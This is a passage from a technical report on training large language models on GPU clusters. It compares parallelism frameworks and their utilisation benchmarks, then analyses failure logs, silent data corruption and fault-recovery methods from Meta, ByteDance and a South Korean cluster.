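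The paper's strong-scaling test is more informative. It used a model the size of GPT-3 and a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences to compare the paper's mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism with full ZeRO sharding on its own.

| GPUs | Mixed parallelism, teraFLOP/s per GPU | Days for 300 billion tokens | Sharding alone, teraFLOP/s per GPU | Days for 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 153 | 84 | 144 | 90 |
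| 768 | 149 | 43 | 88 | 74 |
| 1,536 | 141 | 23 | 44 | 74 |

With sharding alone, doubling the cluster a second time did not speed up training. Every GPU still had to gather the whole model over the network at each step, but it had only one sequence to process in between. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that ZeRO might have scaled better combined with tensor parallelism, which they did not try. So the test shows a limit of sharding alone and does not establish which software is better.

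The days in the table are extrapolations from short tests. Like the 34-day estimate for OPT-175B, they assume that nothing goes wrong.

Some of the speed came from details that formulas for memory and traffic don't cover. When Narayanan and colleagues fused several small operations into single GPU programs, throughput for the GPT-3-sized model rose 19%, from 113 to 135 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

A larger gain followed in 2022, again on Selene. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* showed that some intermediate results of attention take up a great deal of memory but need little computation to recreate. For GPT-3, discarding only those results saves 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% to the arithmetic, instead of the third added by recomputing everything. Together with sequence parallelism, this made training about 30% faster. A 530-billion-parameter model reached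 54% utilisation on 2,240 GPUs, compared with about 39% for a model of the same size on 2,520 GPUs the year before.

### What higher utilisation is worth

For a fixed run, the cost in GPU-days is inversely proportional to utilisation:

GPU-days = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

OPT-175B needed 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, not counting recomputation. On A100s with a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, that comes to:

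- 33,400 GPU-days at 35% utilisation, or about 33 days on 1,024 GPUs
- 23,400 GPU-days at 50% utilisation, or about 23 days on 1,024 GPUs

The improvement saves 10,000 GPU-days, or 30%. That is worth nearly $600,000 at the $2,500 an hour that Meta's team gave as the cost of its 1,024 GPUs. A team running at 35% utilisation would need 43% more GPUs to finish in the same time. Software that closes this gap is valuable to a group with a fixed allocation, but the gain is small compared with the 200-fold difference in computing between the Marin project's run and Grok 4.

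### MegaScale on up to 12,288 GPUs

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, built its own training system on top of Megatron-LM. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares that system with a January 2023 version of Megatron-LM on a 175-billion-parameter model.

| GPUs | Sequences per batch | Megatron-LM utilisation | MegaScale utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 53.0% | 65.3% |
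| 1,024 | 768 | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| 12,288 | 6,144 | 41.2% | 55.2% |

On 12,288 GPUs, MegaScale was 1.34 times as fast and would have processed 300 billion tokens in 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

The drop in Megatron-LM's utilisation between 3,072 and 12,288 GPUs shows why such tests are necessary. With the batch size fixed, each copy of the model gets a quarter as many sequences, so its pipeline is idle for a larger share of the time. If each micro-batch is one sequence, that share should rise from 0.9% to 3.6%, which explains about a sixth of the measured loss. Most of the rest probably comes from communication and slow machines, which are much harder to predict.

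Jiang and colleagues tested where the gain came from by adding their changes one at a time on 256 GPUs, starting with a batch of 256 sequences.

| Change | Gain in utilisation, percentage points | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing attention and feed-forward blocks side by side | 4.6 | 26% |
| Limiting attention to a window of nearby tokens | 1.0 | 6% |
| Hiding tensor-parallel communication behind computation | 2.2 | 13% |
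| Hiding pipeline communication | 2.5 | 14% |
| Hiding data-parallel communication | 1.5 | 9% |
| Faster attention and other operations | 1.7 | 10% |
| Better data loading and removal of troublesome code | 1.1 | 6% |
| A different optimiser, LAMB, with three times the batch | 3.0 | 17% |
| Total | 17.6 | 100% |

About half of the gain comes from the first two changes and the last, which alter the model or how it learns. They are legitimate ways to train faster, but a team training a standard model in the standard way can't use them. Jiang and colleagues checked that these changes did not harm learning, though only on a 13-billion-parameter model.

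The total is also too high, because the final step triples the batch size while the baseline keeps the smaller one. Megatron-LM reached 53.0% on 256 GPUs with the larger batch, so the gain at equal batch size is about 12 points. The breakdown comes from 256 GPUs, so each change's share of the gain may be quite different on 12,288, where hiding communication probably matters more.

A second test raises doubts about the baseline. Jiang and colleagues also trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 GPUs, and measured 49.2% for Megatron-LM and 54.3% for MegaScale. Nvidia's engineers had already reported 54.2% for Megatron-LM in 2022, with the same number of GPUs, the same batch size and a nearly identical model. The clusters differed, so ByteDance's measurement may be accurate. But Nvidia's engineers got five more points out of Megatron-LM on their cluster, about as much as MegaScale gained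 over it on ByteDance's. Researchers nearly always know their own system better than the one they compare it with, and a published speed-up partly reflects that difference in skill.

Speed also depends on which machines a job gets. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of their machines were substantially slower than the rest, and that peak utilisation became consistent between runs only after they excluded those machines. In long runs, utilisation also fell over thousands of steps, too gradually for a test of a few dozen steps to show. The GPUs were computing as fast as before, but they drifted out of step and waited longer for one another at each exchange. The engineers traced this to irregular clean-up of unused memory and a few PyTorch operations.

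### Current frameworks

By 2026, a team could download software with most of these techniques built in. *TorchTitan* reports speed-ups on H100 GPUs of 65% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs, 13% for a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 and 30% for the 405-billion-parameter model on 512. Its developers measured these gains against baselines they set up themselves, so the figures show how much the added techniques speed up training within TorchTitan, not how TorchTitan compares with Megatron-LM.

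Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports speeds for the current successor to the code that Narayanan and colleagues tested. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 685 billion parameters, the software reached 1,048 teraFLOP/s per GPU on Nvidia's GB200 chips and 1,233 on the newer GB300. The GB300 result is over seven times the 2021 figure, mostly because the chips are better. The GB300 was 18% faster than the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% faster on Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, so even a careful benchmark of one model only roughly predicts results on another. Utilisation is also harder to compare when software can train in 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, because the chip has a different peak speed for each.

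The same engineers found that matrix multiplication, the work GPUs do best, took about 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the rest went on sorting tokens and on many small operations. Sending tokens to their experts can take up to 60% of training time if nobody optimises it. A team that learned to train dense models in 2022 therefore had to relearn part of the job to train mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3.

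Users can gain more from switching frameworks than the margins in these papers suggest. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John and colleagues, 2025) describes a German project that switched from an older offshoot of Megatron-LM to Nvidia's maintained version and cut the time per step by 75%. The paper does not isolate the cause, and several things may have changed at once. Still, a fourfold speed-up after adopting public code is far larger than MegaScale's gain over Megatron-LM.

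MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, so a change that speeds up each step but harms learning brings no advantage. Independent checks of the headline figures remain expensive. Nvidia publishes instructions for repeating its entries, but those for Llama 3.1 405B require at least four GB200 racks, which together hold 288 GPUs. The company's smallest entry used 256 GPUs.

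### Settings that anyone can look up

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published results for a wide range of configurations in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025), which is free to read. The company's engineers ran over 4,100 experiments, or more than 16,000 including test runs, on 8 to 512 H100 GPUs. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, the work took more than six months and a year of GPU time.

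An outsider can look up the fastest configuration that Hugging Face measured for a given model size and number of servers. Each entry lists the number of model copies, GPUs per layer and pipeline stages, the micro-batch size, the ZeRO level and the utilisation to expect. A tool for predicting memory use and scripts for repeating the tests on another cluster are also available. A newcomer whose job runs at 20% utilisation can now tell whether that is normal or a sign of a mistake, which previously only someone who had run a similar job could do.

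The chapter *Finding the Best Training Configuration* turns the results into a procedure. The team first makes the model fit in memory, then reaches the intended batch size, and finally tunes for speed. For models under 10 billion parameters, one method of parallelism on eight GPUs is enough. For large clusters, the chapter gives much the same advice as *TorchTitan* and as Narayanan and colleagues.

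The map covers only tests with sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of about a million tokens, or roughly 250 sequences. On 512 GPUs, that is less than one sequence per GPU, which helps explain why small models became so inefficient on the larger clusters. Llama 3 405B used batches about 16 times as large for most of its training.

Rankings can also change with the code, because a benchmark of two methods always compares two implementations, even when the same people wrote both. In Hugging Face's tests, tensor parallelism was at first faster than pipeline parallelism. The order reversed after the engineers improved their pipeline code, and they expected it to reverse again once they improved the tensor-parallel code.

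The experiments went less smoothly than the finished map suggests. Jobs hung indefinitely, tests that should have taken minutes took hours, and the scheduling software sometimes stopped jobs so abruptly that servers failed. The engineers spent much of their time reading network logs and making restarts faster. Readers can use the resulting settings without repeating that work, but they don't get the practice in fixing a broken cluster.

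### Practising on a few GPUs

Even engineers at large companies rarely get thousands of GPUs for experiments, because the GPUs are busy with production runs. Shrinking the job is a poor substitute, because with fewer copies of the model, each GPU stores a larger share of the optimiser's state. A configuration that works on the full cluster may therefore run out of memory on a smaller one. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes PrismLLM, an emulator developed at Alibaba that keeps the job at full size but runs only a small part of it at a time.

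PrismLLM first runs the training program on a few GPUs, one group of simulated GPUs at a time, recording every operation and what it has to wait for. Since running many processes on one chip distorts their timing, the system then runs each group again at normal speed, while other GPUs stand in for the ones it communicates with. It aligns the timings into one schedule for the whole cluster. Copies of the model do the same work, so PrismLLM needs to record only one.

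Engineers then choose which GPUs to observe, usually those in one server, and run the unmodified training code on them. At least one other server stands in for the rest of the cluster by sending the right amounts of data at the recorded times.

Jia and colleagues compared the emulator with real runs of mixture-of-experts models on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs. Its step-time predictions were off by 0.58% on average and 1.98% at worst, and its peak-memory predictions by less than 0.01%. SimAI, a simulator that models the hardware instead of using it, was off by 77% on average in their tests. The SimAI result calls for caution, as baseline results usually do, but the comparison with real runs does not depend on it. They also emulated 8,192 GPUs on two servers, but their test cluster was too small to check the result.

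Alibaba's engineers use PrismLLM to tune production jobs. In one search, it found settings up to 3.1% better than their experts' and used 87.5% fewer GPU-hours than trials on a single copy of the model. It also helped them find out why a job ran 14% too slowly. They tested servers in pairs against the expected step time and found one that had overheated and slowed its GPUs.

The code is public, and in common configurations it needs only two eight-GPU servers, which many university groups could get. With them, a student could practise dividing a trillion-parameter model, run out of memory and find out why, and see how each setting affects the step time. This kind of experience used to require a cluster. The servers need the same type of GPU as the cluster they imitate. All the uses that Jia and colleagues describe come from engineers who already work with large clusters, and whether newcomers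 learn much from it is untested.

Emulation would also leave out much of what makes a long run difficult. The emulator can include slow machines, and its average error with them was still only 0.65%, but Jia and colleagues had first measured those machines on the full cluster. It can't be used to find out how often an unfamiliar cluster breaks down. Two servers also would not have overloaded the storage system, as 60 did in the South Korean run. A few dozen emulated steps give no practice in deciding how to respond to a loss spike in the fifth week.

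### Tests on shared machines

ByteDance ran its tests on dedicated clusters, but most academic teams use public supercomputers, where other people's jobs share the network. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports over 450 experiments on training under these shared conditions, run on six systems with up to 2,400 GPUs. The systems included four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers: JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

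Within one eight-GPU server, communication took less than about 10% of the time. Jobs that ran across servers and combined several kinds of parallelism generally spent 30 to 50% of their time on it. When these jobs ran alone, they still scaled well, mostly keeping at least 75% of their efficiency as GPUs were added, and the GPUs' location in the building made little difference.

When other jobs were running, training speed could depend on where the scheduler placed a job's servers in the network. On JUPITER, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model slowed by about 15% on average when the servers were scattered across the network, but by only 5% when they were kept in groups of four on the same switch. On Leonardo, a mixture-of-experts job on about a thousand GPUs took 65% longer on average when its servers were spread over more than ten sections of the network. Comparable jobs on LUMI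 hardly slowed at all. Raffi and colleagues suggest that LUMI's eight GPUs per server, instead of four, keep more of the traffic off the shared network.

These figures come from a benchmark that sends real data over the network but replaces each training computation with a pause, lasting as long as the chip would need at its theoretical limit. Real software is slower, and on one LUMI server actual PyTorch training took about 2.5 times as long. If the same ratio held on larger jobs and communication took no longer than before, a measured communication share of 40% would be 16% in real training. The benchmark probably overstates the slowdowns from neighbouring jobs for the same reason, but keeping a job's servers close together should still help. A team on a shared machine can ask for such a placement, but it has to know that placement matters, which it would not learn from speed tests on private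 clusters.

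## What failure records from large clusters show

A speed test of a few dozen steps usually ends before anything breaks, so engineers rely on logs from working clusters to learn what breaks over weeks and how often. Conditions change during the period a log covers, as operators replace parts, update drivers and change the training code. Each company also uses its own definition of a failure.

### What stops a large run

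The best-known record covers 54 days of pre-training for Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or for changes to settings or data, and the other 419 were unexpected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists their causes, and Salpekar and colleagues give a similar list for a later Meta job that ran repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. The table also shows each cause as a rate per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server.

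| Cause | Llama 3: stops | Llama 3: rate | Later job: stops | Later job: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 1.34 | 50 | 0.17 |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 0.65 | 155 | 0.53 |
| Software bug | 54 | 0.49 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 0.32 | 36 | 0.12 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 0.29 | 42 | 0.14 |
| Communication time-out | 7 | 0.06 | 61 | 0.21 |
| Silent data corruption or numerical error | 6 | 0.05 | 37 | 0.13 |
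| Devices on the server's internal data links | none listed | – | 122 | 0.41 |
| Other | 65 | 0.59 | 127 | 0.43 |
| All unexpected stops | 419 | 3.8 | 678 | 2.3 |

GPU problems of all kinds caused 268 of Llama 3's unexpected stops, or 64%. Meta's paper gives 58.7% because it lists the 148 stops caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, when they are 35%. The servers' main processors caused only two stops. Staff needed to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days, since Meta's software handled the rest. Without that software, people would have had to deal with nearly eight unexpected stops a day.

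Between the two jobs, the rate of faulty GPUs fell eightfold. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for specific faults and quicker removal of suspect machines. Memory faults fell much less and became the largest cause of failures. Faults in devices on the internal data links went from negligible to the second largest cause, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. An engineer who had learned from Llama 3 which parts to suspect would have had to relearn some of that for the next cluster.

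The later job ran on twice as many GPUs as Llama 3 and stopped about every 2.6 hours, compared with an unexpected stop every 3.1 hours for Llama 3. Meta had therefore nearly offset the effect of doubling the cluster. The later job spent 95 to 97% of its time on effective training.

The average time between failures depends on which stops are counted. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the Llama 3 record for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure divides the record's 54 days by all 466 stops, including the planned ones. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to about one every four hours.

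Some effects of scale don't appear in a failure count. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because GPUs slow down in the midday heat. When all the GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts within moments, which strained the electricity supply.

### Measured and projected failure rates

Kokolis and colleagues followed two whole research clusters at Meta, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs and the other with about 8,000, for 11 months. Over 90% of the four million jobs run on them needed no more than one server. On the larger cluster, hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the computing time. Most researchers there would seldom have seen a hardware failure, while the few who ran the largest jobs saw them regularly. Even in a company with thousands of GPUs, then, only a small group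 gets much practice dealing with failures.

For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one. From the higher rate, they projected a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072, although they had measured jobs only up to about 4,000 GPUs. The projection was too pessimistic for Llama 3, which went 3.1 hours between unexpected stops on 16,384 GPUs, but that run used newer chips on a different cluster.

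The study reports 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, but its own failure rate implies about 29 hours at that size and 7 hours at 4,096 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues also report around 10 hours between failures for jobs of about 4,000 GPUs, so the 7.9-hour figure probably belongs to jobs larger than 1,024 GPUs. The comparison of 8-GPU and 1,024-GPU jobs is therefore weak evidence for the proportional rule. Measurements on the study's larger cluster are better evidence, because they closely follow the rule from 32 to 4,096 GPUs.

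Their figures for effective training time are also partly projections. They could not reliably track lost work across so many jobs, so they combined real interruptions with an assumed hourly checkpoint and five-minute restart. On those assumptions, effective training time was over 90% for the largest high-priority jobs. It would be 70% for a single job filling the 16,000-GPU cluster, or 93% if that job saved a checkpoint every five minutes.

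An average over 11 months also hides large swings. The failure rate on the larger cluster varied about sevenfold, from a monthly average of roughly 2.5 to peaks of 17.5. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links drove the rate up in the summer of 2024. A cluster may also record few failures because it has few checks. Each time operators added an automatic health check, the recorded failure rate tended to rise, because they could now see faults that had probably been there all along.

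Some servers failed repeatedly without triggering any check. Kokolis and colleagues call them "lemon nodes". They found 40 by looking at each server's error codes, repair tickets and failed jobs over 28 days. The 24 on the larger cluster made up 1.2% of its servers. After operators removed these servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs dropped from 14% to 4%.

Researchers had kept their own lists of servers to avoid, based on past trouble. A large number of servers were on at least one list, but the lists did not correlate strongly with actual failures. This was probably because no researcher's jobs ran on the same server often enough to distinguish a bad machine from bad luck. A company that keeps logs for every server can identify the bad ones better than its most experienced user can.

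### Faults without a clear cause

Wan and colleagues counted 55,365 incidents across 778,135 jobs on ByteDance's training platform over three months. Because the jobs were of all sizes, the counts indicate which kinds of incident are common across the platform, not how often one large run stops. Errors reported by Nvidia's GPU software made up 36% of incidents, deliberate stops to change a job's code or data made up 17%, and jobs that hung without an error message made up 10%.

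ByteDance's engineers can find most faults quickly from an error message. Detection takes about a minute, and locating the faulty machine takes 2 to 15 minutes. But a hung job may write nothing to its log until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes, and engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one such case by hand.

The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses, where a program tries to use memory it has no right to. Users' code caused 41 of them and the infrastructure caused 21. Of 26 hung jobs, the infrastructure caused 21 and code caused 5. A newcomer can look up what an error message means, but would still have to find out whether code or infrastructure caused the error.

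ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, often replaces suspect machines before the fault has been diagnosed. When a job hangs, it collects the list of functions each process is running. Most healthy machines show the same list. ByteRobust finds the machines that differ, works out which parallel group they share, and replaces the whole group. In a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight servers when only one or two are faulty. The job resumes while staff test the removed servers. In one case, they needed several days to find that two of six removed servers had defective GPU cores.

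With this approach, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached up to 97% effective training time. Across 19 large jobs, immediately replacing a machine resolved 33% of failures, simply restarting resolved 23%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%. The high share resolved by restarting suggests that engineers fixed many failures without ever learning the cause.

Meta's engineers put more effort into identifying the faulty machine. Their software maps which GPUs are waiting for which others and looks for the one that the whole job is waiting for. They tested it by causing about 1,500 faults in jobs of a few hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The engineers chose these faults, so real ones may be harder to locate.

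### Slow machines and uneven work

A list of interruptions leaves out the delays caused by stragglers. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time stragglers added to 3,079 pre-training jobs that ByteDance ran between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. Using records of when each operation started and finished, they simulated how long each job would have taken if matching operations had equal durations. They attributed the difference between the simulated and actual times to stragglers.

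By this measure, 42.5% of the jobs took at least 10% longer than necessary, and the worst wasted 45% of their allocated computing. *From Detection to Recovery* cites the study as finding that 10.4% of GPU-hours were wasted overall, over three times the share that ByteDance's 9,600-GPU job lost to interruptions at its best.

The main causes were an uneven division of layers between pipeline stages, batches in which some GPUs received longer texts than others, and pauses while the software cleared unused memory. Faulty hardware contributed little. Lin and colleagues count any GPU that finishes late as a straggler, even if it had more work to do, so part of the result follows from their definition. The result still gives an engineer with a slow job reason to check how the work is divided before looking for a broken machine.

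Lin and colleagues found that stragglers did not slow larger jobs more than smaller ones. This suggests that random hardware trouble was not the main cause, since it would affect larger jobs more. The slowdown was also similar from step to step within most affected jobs, which fits a lasting imbalance better than intermittent faults. However, larger jobs may have received more careful tuning, which could hide an effect of size.

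### Silent data corruption

A hardware fault can also make a GPU produce an incorrect result without triggering an error signal, which *TrainSDC* (2026) calls silent data corruption. In data-parallel training, the incorrect result can enter a gradient, and the next collective operation adds that gradient to all the others. Every copy of the model then makes the same wrong update, so comparing the copies afterwards doesn't reveal which machine was at fault.

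The damage may show up later as a loss spike, or only as a somewhat worse model. *TrainSDC* reports that the largest initial error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real cases on servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They trained the same model on healthy and faulty servers with otherwise identical arithmetic. The gradient errors were mostly small, but the models could end up with different parameters, and the loss sometimes spiked.

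In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to over 10 million. Engineers could trace these values to the server holding that part of the model only because the error was so conspicuous, and they confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

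Testing every GPU can still miss faults, because a fault may appear only at certain temperatures, with certain inputs or in certain number formats. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases. Engineers there spent more than eight hours on stress tests to find the machines behind one fault that depended on the number format. Invalid numbers in the loss took them over an hour to resolve on average, compared with a minute and a half for ordinary GPU software errors.

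When other methods fail, ByteRobust repeats a shortened version of the job on groups of servers. In an example with 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, it first divides them into six groups of four neighbours, and the error appears only in the group with servers 12 to 15. It then regroups them so that the servers in each group are six apart, and the error appears only in the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19. Server 13 is the only one in both failing groups. Two rounds are enough only if a single server is faulty and the fault recurs both times.

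Meta's engineers run the same training steps repeatedly on a server in a mode where every run must give exactly the same result. If the saved models differ, the server is faulty. This mode requires turning off some of the fastest routines, so it suits testing better than normal training.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes a defence that takes less compute. It looks for suspicious parameter updates and repeats the latest step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, in tests with deliberately introduced faults. It would presumably fail if the fault recurred every time the step was repeated.

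Published counts include only the corruption that somebody noticed. The rate in Meta's later job was more than twice the rate in Llama 3's training, but the later category also includes other numerical errors, and Meta had better detection tools by then. The true rate of corruption may therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### From 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs

Meta's ordinary method, restarting the whole job from a checkpoint, worked well on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect it to fail on 100,000, where they put the time between failures at 18 minutes. A full restart took up to ten minutes in their tests, even after much work to shorten it. That leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18:

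(18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

Setting up the connections between GPUs takes up a good part of the ten minutes. It took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 on 98,000, so six times as many GPUs took twelve times as long. These times already include Meta's improvements. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a communication library that Meta built on Nvidia's standard one, and reports that it cut the time to start training by a factor of up to 11 on 96,000 GPUs. If the same factor applied to the 200 seconds, the standard library would need over half an hour, which is longer than the expected time between failures.

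Salpekar and colleagues' system restarts only the affected part of the job. In their full-scale test, they divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas, each a group of 8,192 GPUs holding a complete copy of the model. When one GPU fails, its whole replica drops out, and the system proceeds as follows:

1. The other replicas wait 60 seconds for the missing gradients, then form a new exchange group without the failed replica.
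2. Within each remaining replica, the GPUs check whether they all completed the gradient exchange. If they did, they update the model. If not, they discard the gradients and try the step again.
3. The 11 healthy replicas continue training while the failed one gets a replacement server and restarts.
4. The restarted replica copies the latest model state from the healthy ones while they compute the next step.
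5. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero. This leaves the sum unchanged, but the returning replica receives the sum too and makes the same update as the others. All 12 then hold identical parameters and continue together.

Repairing the replica still takes ten minutes, but the whole cluster stands idle for only about three of them. For the other seven, 11 of the 12 replicas are working. In each 18-minute period, the cluster therefore does the equivalent of

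8 + 7 × 11/12 = 14.4 minutes of training

which is 80% of the time. (The printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, evidently a slip, since only 11/12 gives 80%.)

The 80% is a calculation based on one test, in which Salpekar and colleagues stopped one replica and brought it back. The failure held up the cluster for about three minutes and the replica's return for another 100 seconds, nearly five minutes in total. They blame 90 seconds on a software bug and on a program that smooths out the power swings seen with Llama 3. They had a remedy for each but had not yet repeated the test. Using the measured delays, the same calculation gives about 71%.

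The 44% figure, on the other hand, overstates how well the ordinary method does, because it leaves out the work that a full restart repeats from the last checkpoint. Even with a save every five minutes, repeating that work would take another two and a half minutes per failure on average and lower the figure to 31%. The new system repeats at most the current step.

Continuing with fewer replicas also changes how much data each step uses, which could affect learning. In tests on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues repeatedly removed up to three replicas at once and saw only temporary fluctuations in the models' progress. Those models had 3 billion active parameters, while the full-scale test used one with several trillion. A direct comparison at full size would require two complete runs, which hardly any company could afford.

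How much all this gains depends on the 18 minutes, and Meta's own 32,000-GPU job suggests a longer interval. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs make 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, that gives about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. The other records give different answers:

| Record | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
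| Meta's larger research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| South Korean run on 480 GPUs | 7.1 | 16 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and "production data" in another, and they don't explain why it doesn't match their own, lower failure rate. The rate on Meta's older research cluster gives almost exactly 18 minutes, so the figure may come from there. It may also reflect experience with a larger cluster, spread over four buildings, whose new equipment could well have failed more often than the mature 32,000-GPU system.

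If failures came 50 minutes apart, restarting the whole job after each one would leave 80% effective training time, the same as the new system achieves when failures come 18 minutes apart. With 50 minutes between failures, the new system would reach 93%, so it would still be worth having, but restarting everything would no longer be unworkable.

All but one of these rates come from Meta. The runs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4 don't appear in any of the records, and companies with worse results have less reason to publish their results. Salpekar and colleagues note that Google has also reported, without giving details, that it kept training Gemini through local failures by using fewer chips. Meta has published the code of its communication library, so other groups don't have to write their own, but few of them could test it on as many GPUs as it was built for.

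### A cluster of 504 GPUs

*From Detection to Recovery* comes from Lablup, the company whose software manages the South Korean cluster. Training jobs used 60 of the cluster's 63 servers at a time. A failure occurred about every 56 hours, so the operators didn't need Meta's methods, but they had fewer spare machines and less experience to draw on. The loading problem that overwhelmed their storage system had not appeared in tests on two to four servers, and solving it took five organisations.

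A small cluster needs proportionally more spare servers. Lablup's three spares came to 5% of the training servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes another 480-GPU run, which had four spares and hardware trouble almost every week. ByteDance calculates that four spares, or 0.4%, would be enough 99% of the time for a job on 1,024 servers.

Lablup's engineers hoped to predict GPU failures, so they examined 751 kinds of measurement for ten failures with known times and locations. No single measurement gave a consistent warning, and many failures came without any gradual decline. In another case, a GPU corrected a growing number of its own memory errors over 55 days and then disappeared from the system. Nvidia advises operators that they can ignore such corrected errors, so following its guidance would not have helped.

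The report compares automatic and manual recovery over 73 days. The software tried to restart failed jobs about every ten minutes, and 4 of 12 series of retries got training going again (33.3%). Of 104 sessions that people started by hand, 13 reached training (12.5%). This comparison favours the software, because a series could include many attempts while each manual session counted separately. When each automatic retry is counted separately, 4 of 61 succeeded (7%), a lower rate than for manual sessions. One series accounts for 30 of the failures, and without it the rate is 13%, about the same as for manual sessions.

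With only 12 series, one more success or failure would change the automatic rate by eight percentage points. It is also unclear whether people and software faced equally difficult faults. The clearest advantage of automatic restarts was their regularity. People usually restarted a job within two minutes, but sometimes took up to seven hours, particularly at night or on weekends. Restarting a job did not help when the cause of the failure remained. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed the GPU licences, so the job could not get all 60 servers it needed and kept failing for hours.

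Every 60-server training job had to leave out three of the cluster's 63 servers, and operators often chose which ones by giving suspect servers small jobs of their own. Three servers accounted for over half of all exclusions, but that doesn't by itself show they were faulty. If operators had always left out the same three, those would have accounted for every exclusion, whatever their condition.

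None of the three appears among the ten failures that Lablup analysed. Operators compared training speeds between sessions and kept the three out because they seemed slow. Lablup had no record of speed at each step to confirm this, and its contracts prevent it from releasing its operating data. The published logs show when operators set a server aside, but not what made them distrust it.

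## The first published run diaries, 2021–2022

Run diaries give more of the reasons for such decisions than operating logs do, because engineers use them to record what they see, suspect and try during training. As with a case report in medicine, readers can learn a lot from a diary about a problem and its treatment, but little about how often the treatment works.

Until late 2021, outsiders had almost no such account of a very large language model. A survey by the Stanford research centre CRFM (2021) named GPT-J and GPT-Neo, both made by EleutherAI, as the most powerful GPT-type models that anyone could download. The larger had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. By the summer of 2022, outsiders could read about four larger runs: Meta's OPT-175B, BigScience's BLOOM, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and Google's PaLM. The records for OPT-175B and BLOOM were the most detailed.

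### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta's engineers kept the logbook as an ordinary document and added each new entry at the top. Other software already recorded the loss curves, but *Infrastructure and platforms for training* points out that a curve doesn't show why someone changed a setting or stopped a run. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce". Anyone could read its 114 pages, whereas Meta (2022) reported in July 2022 that it had given 668 institutions access to the model, OPT-175B, out of more than 4,500 applicants.

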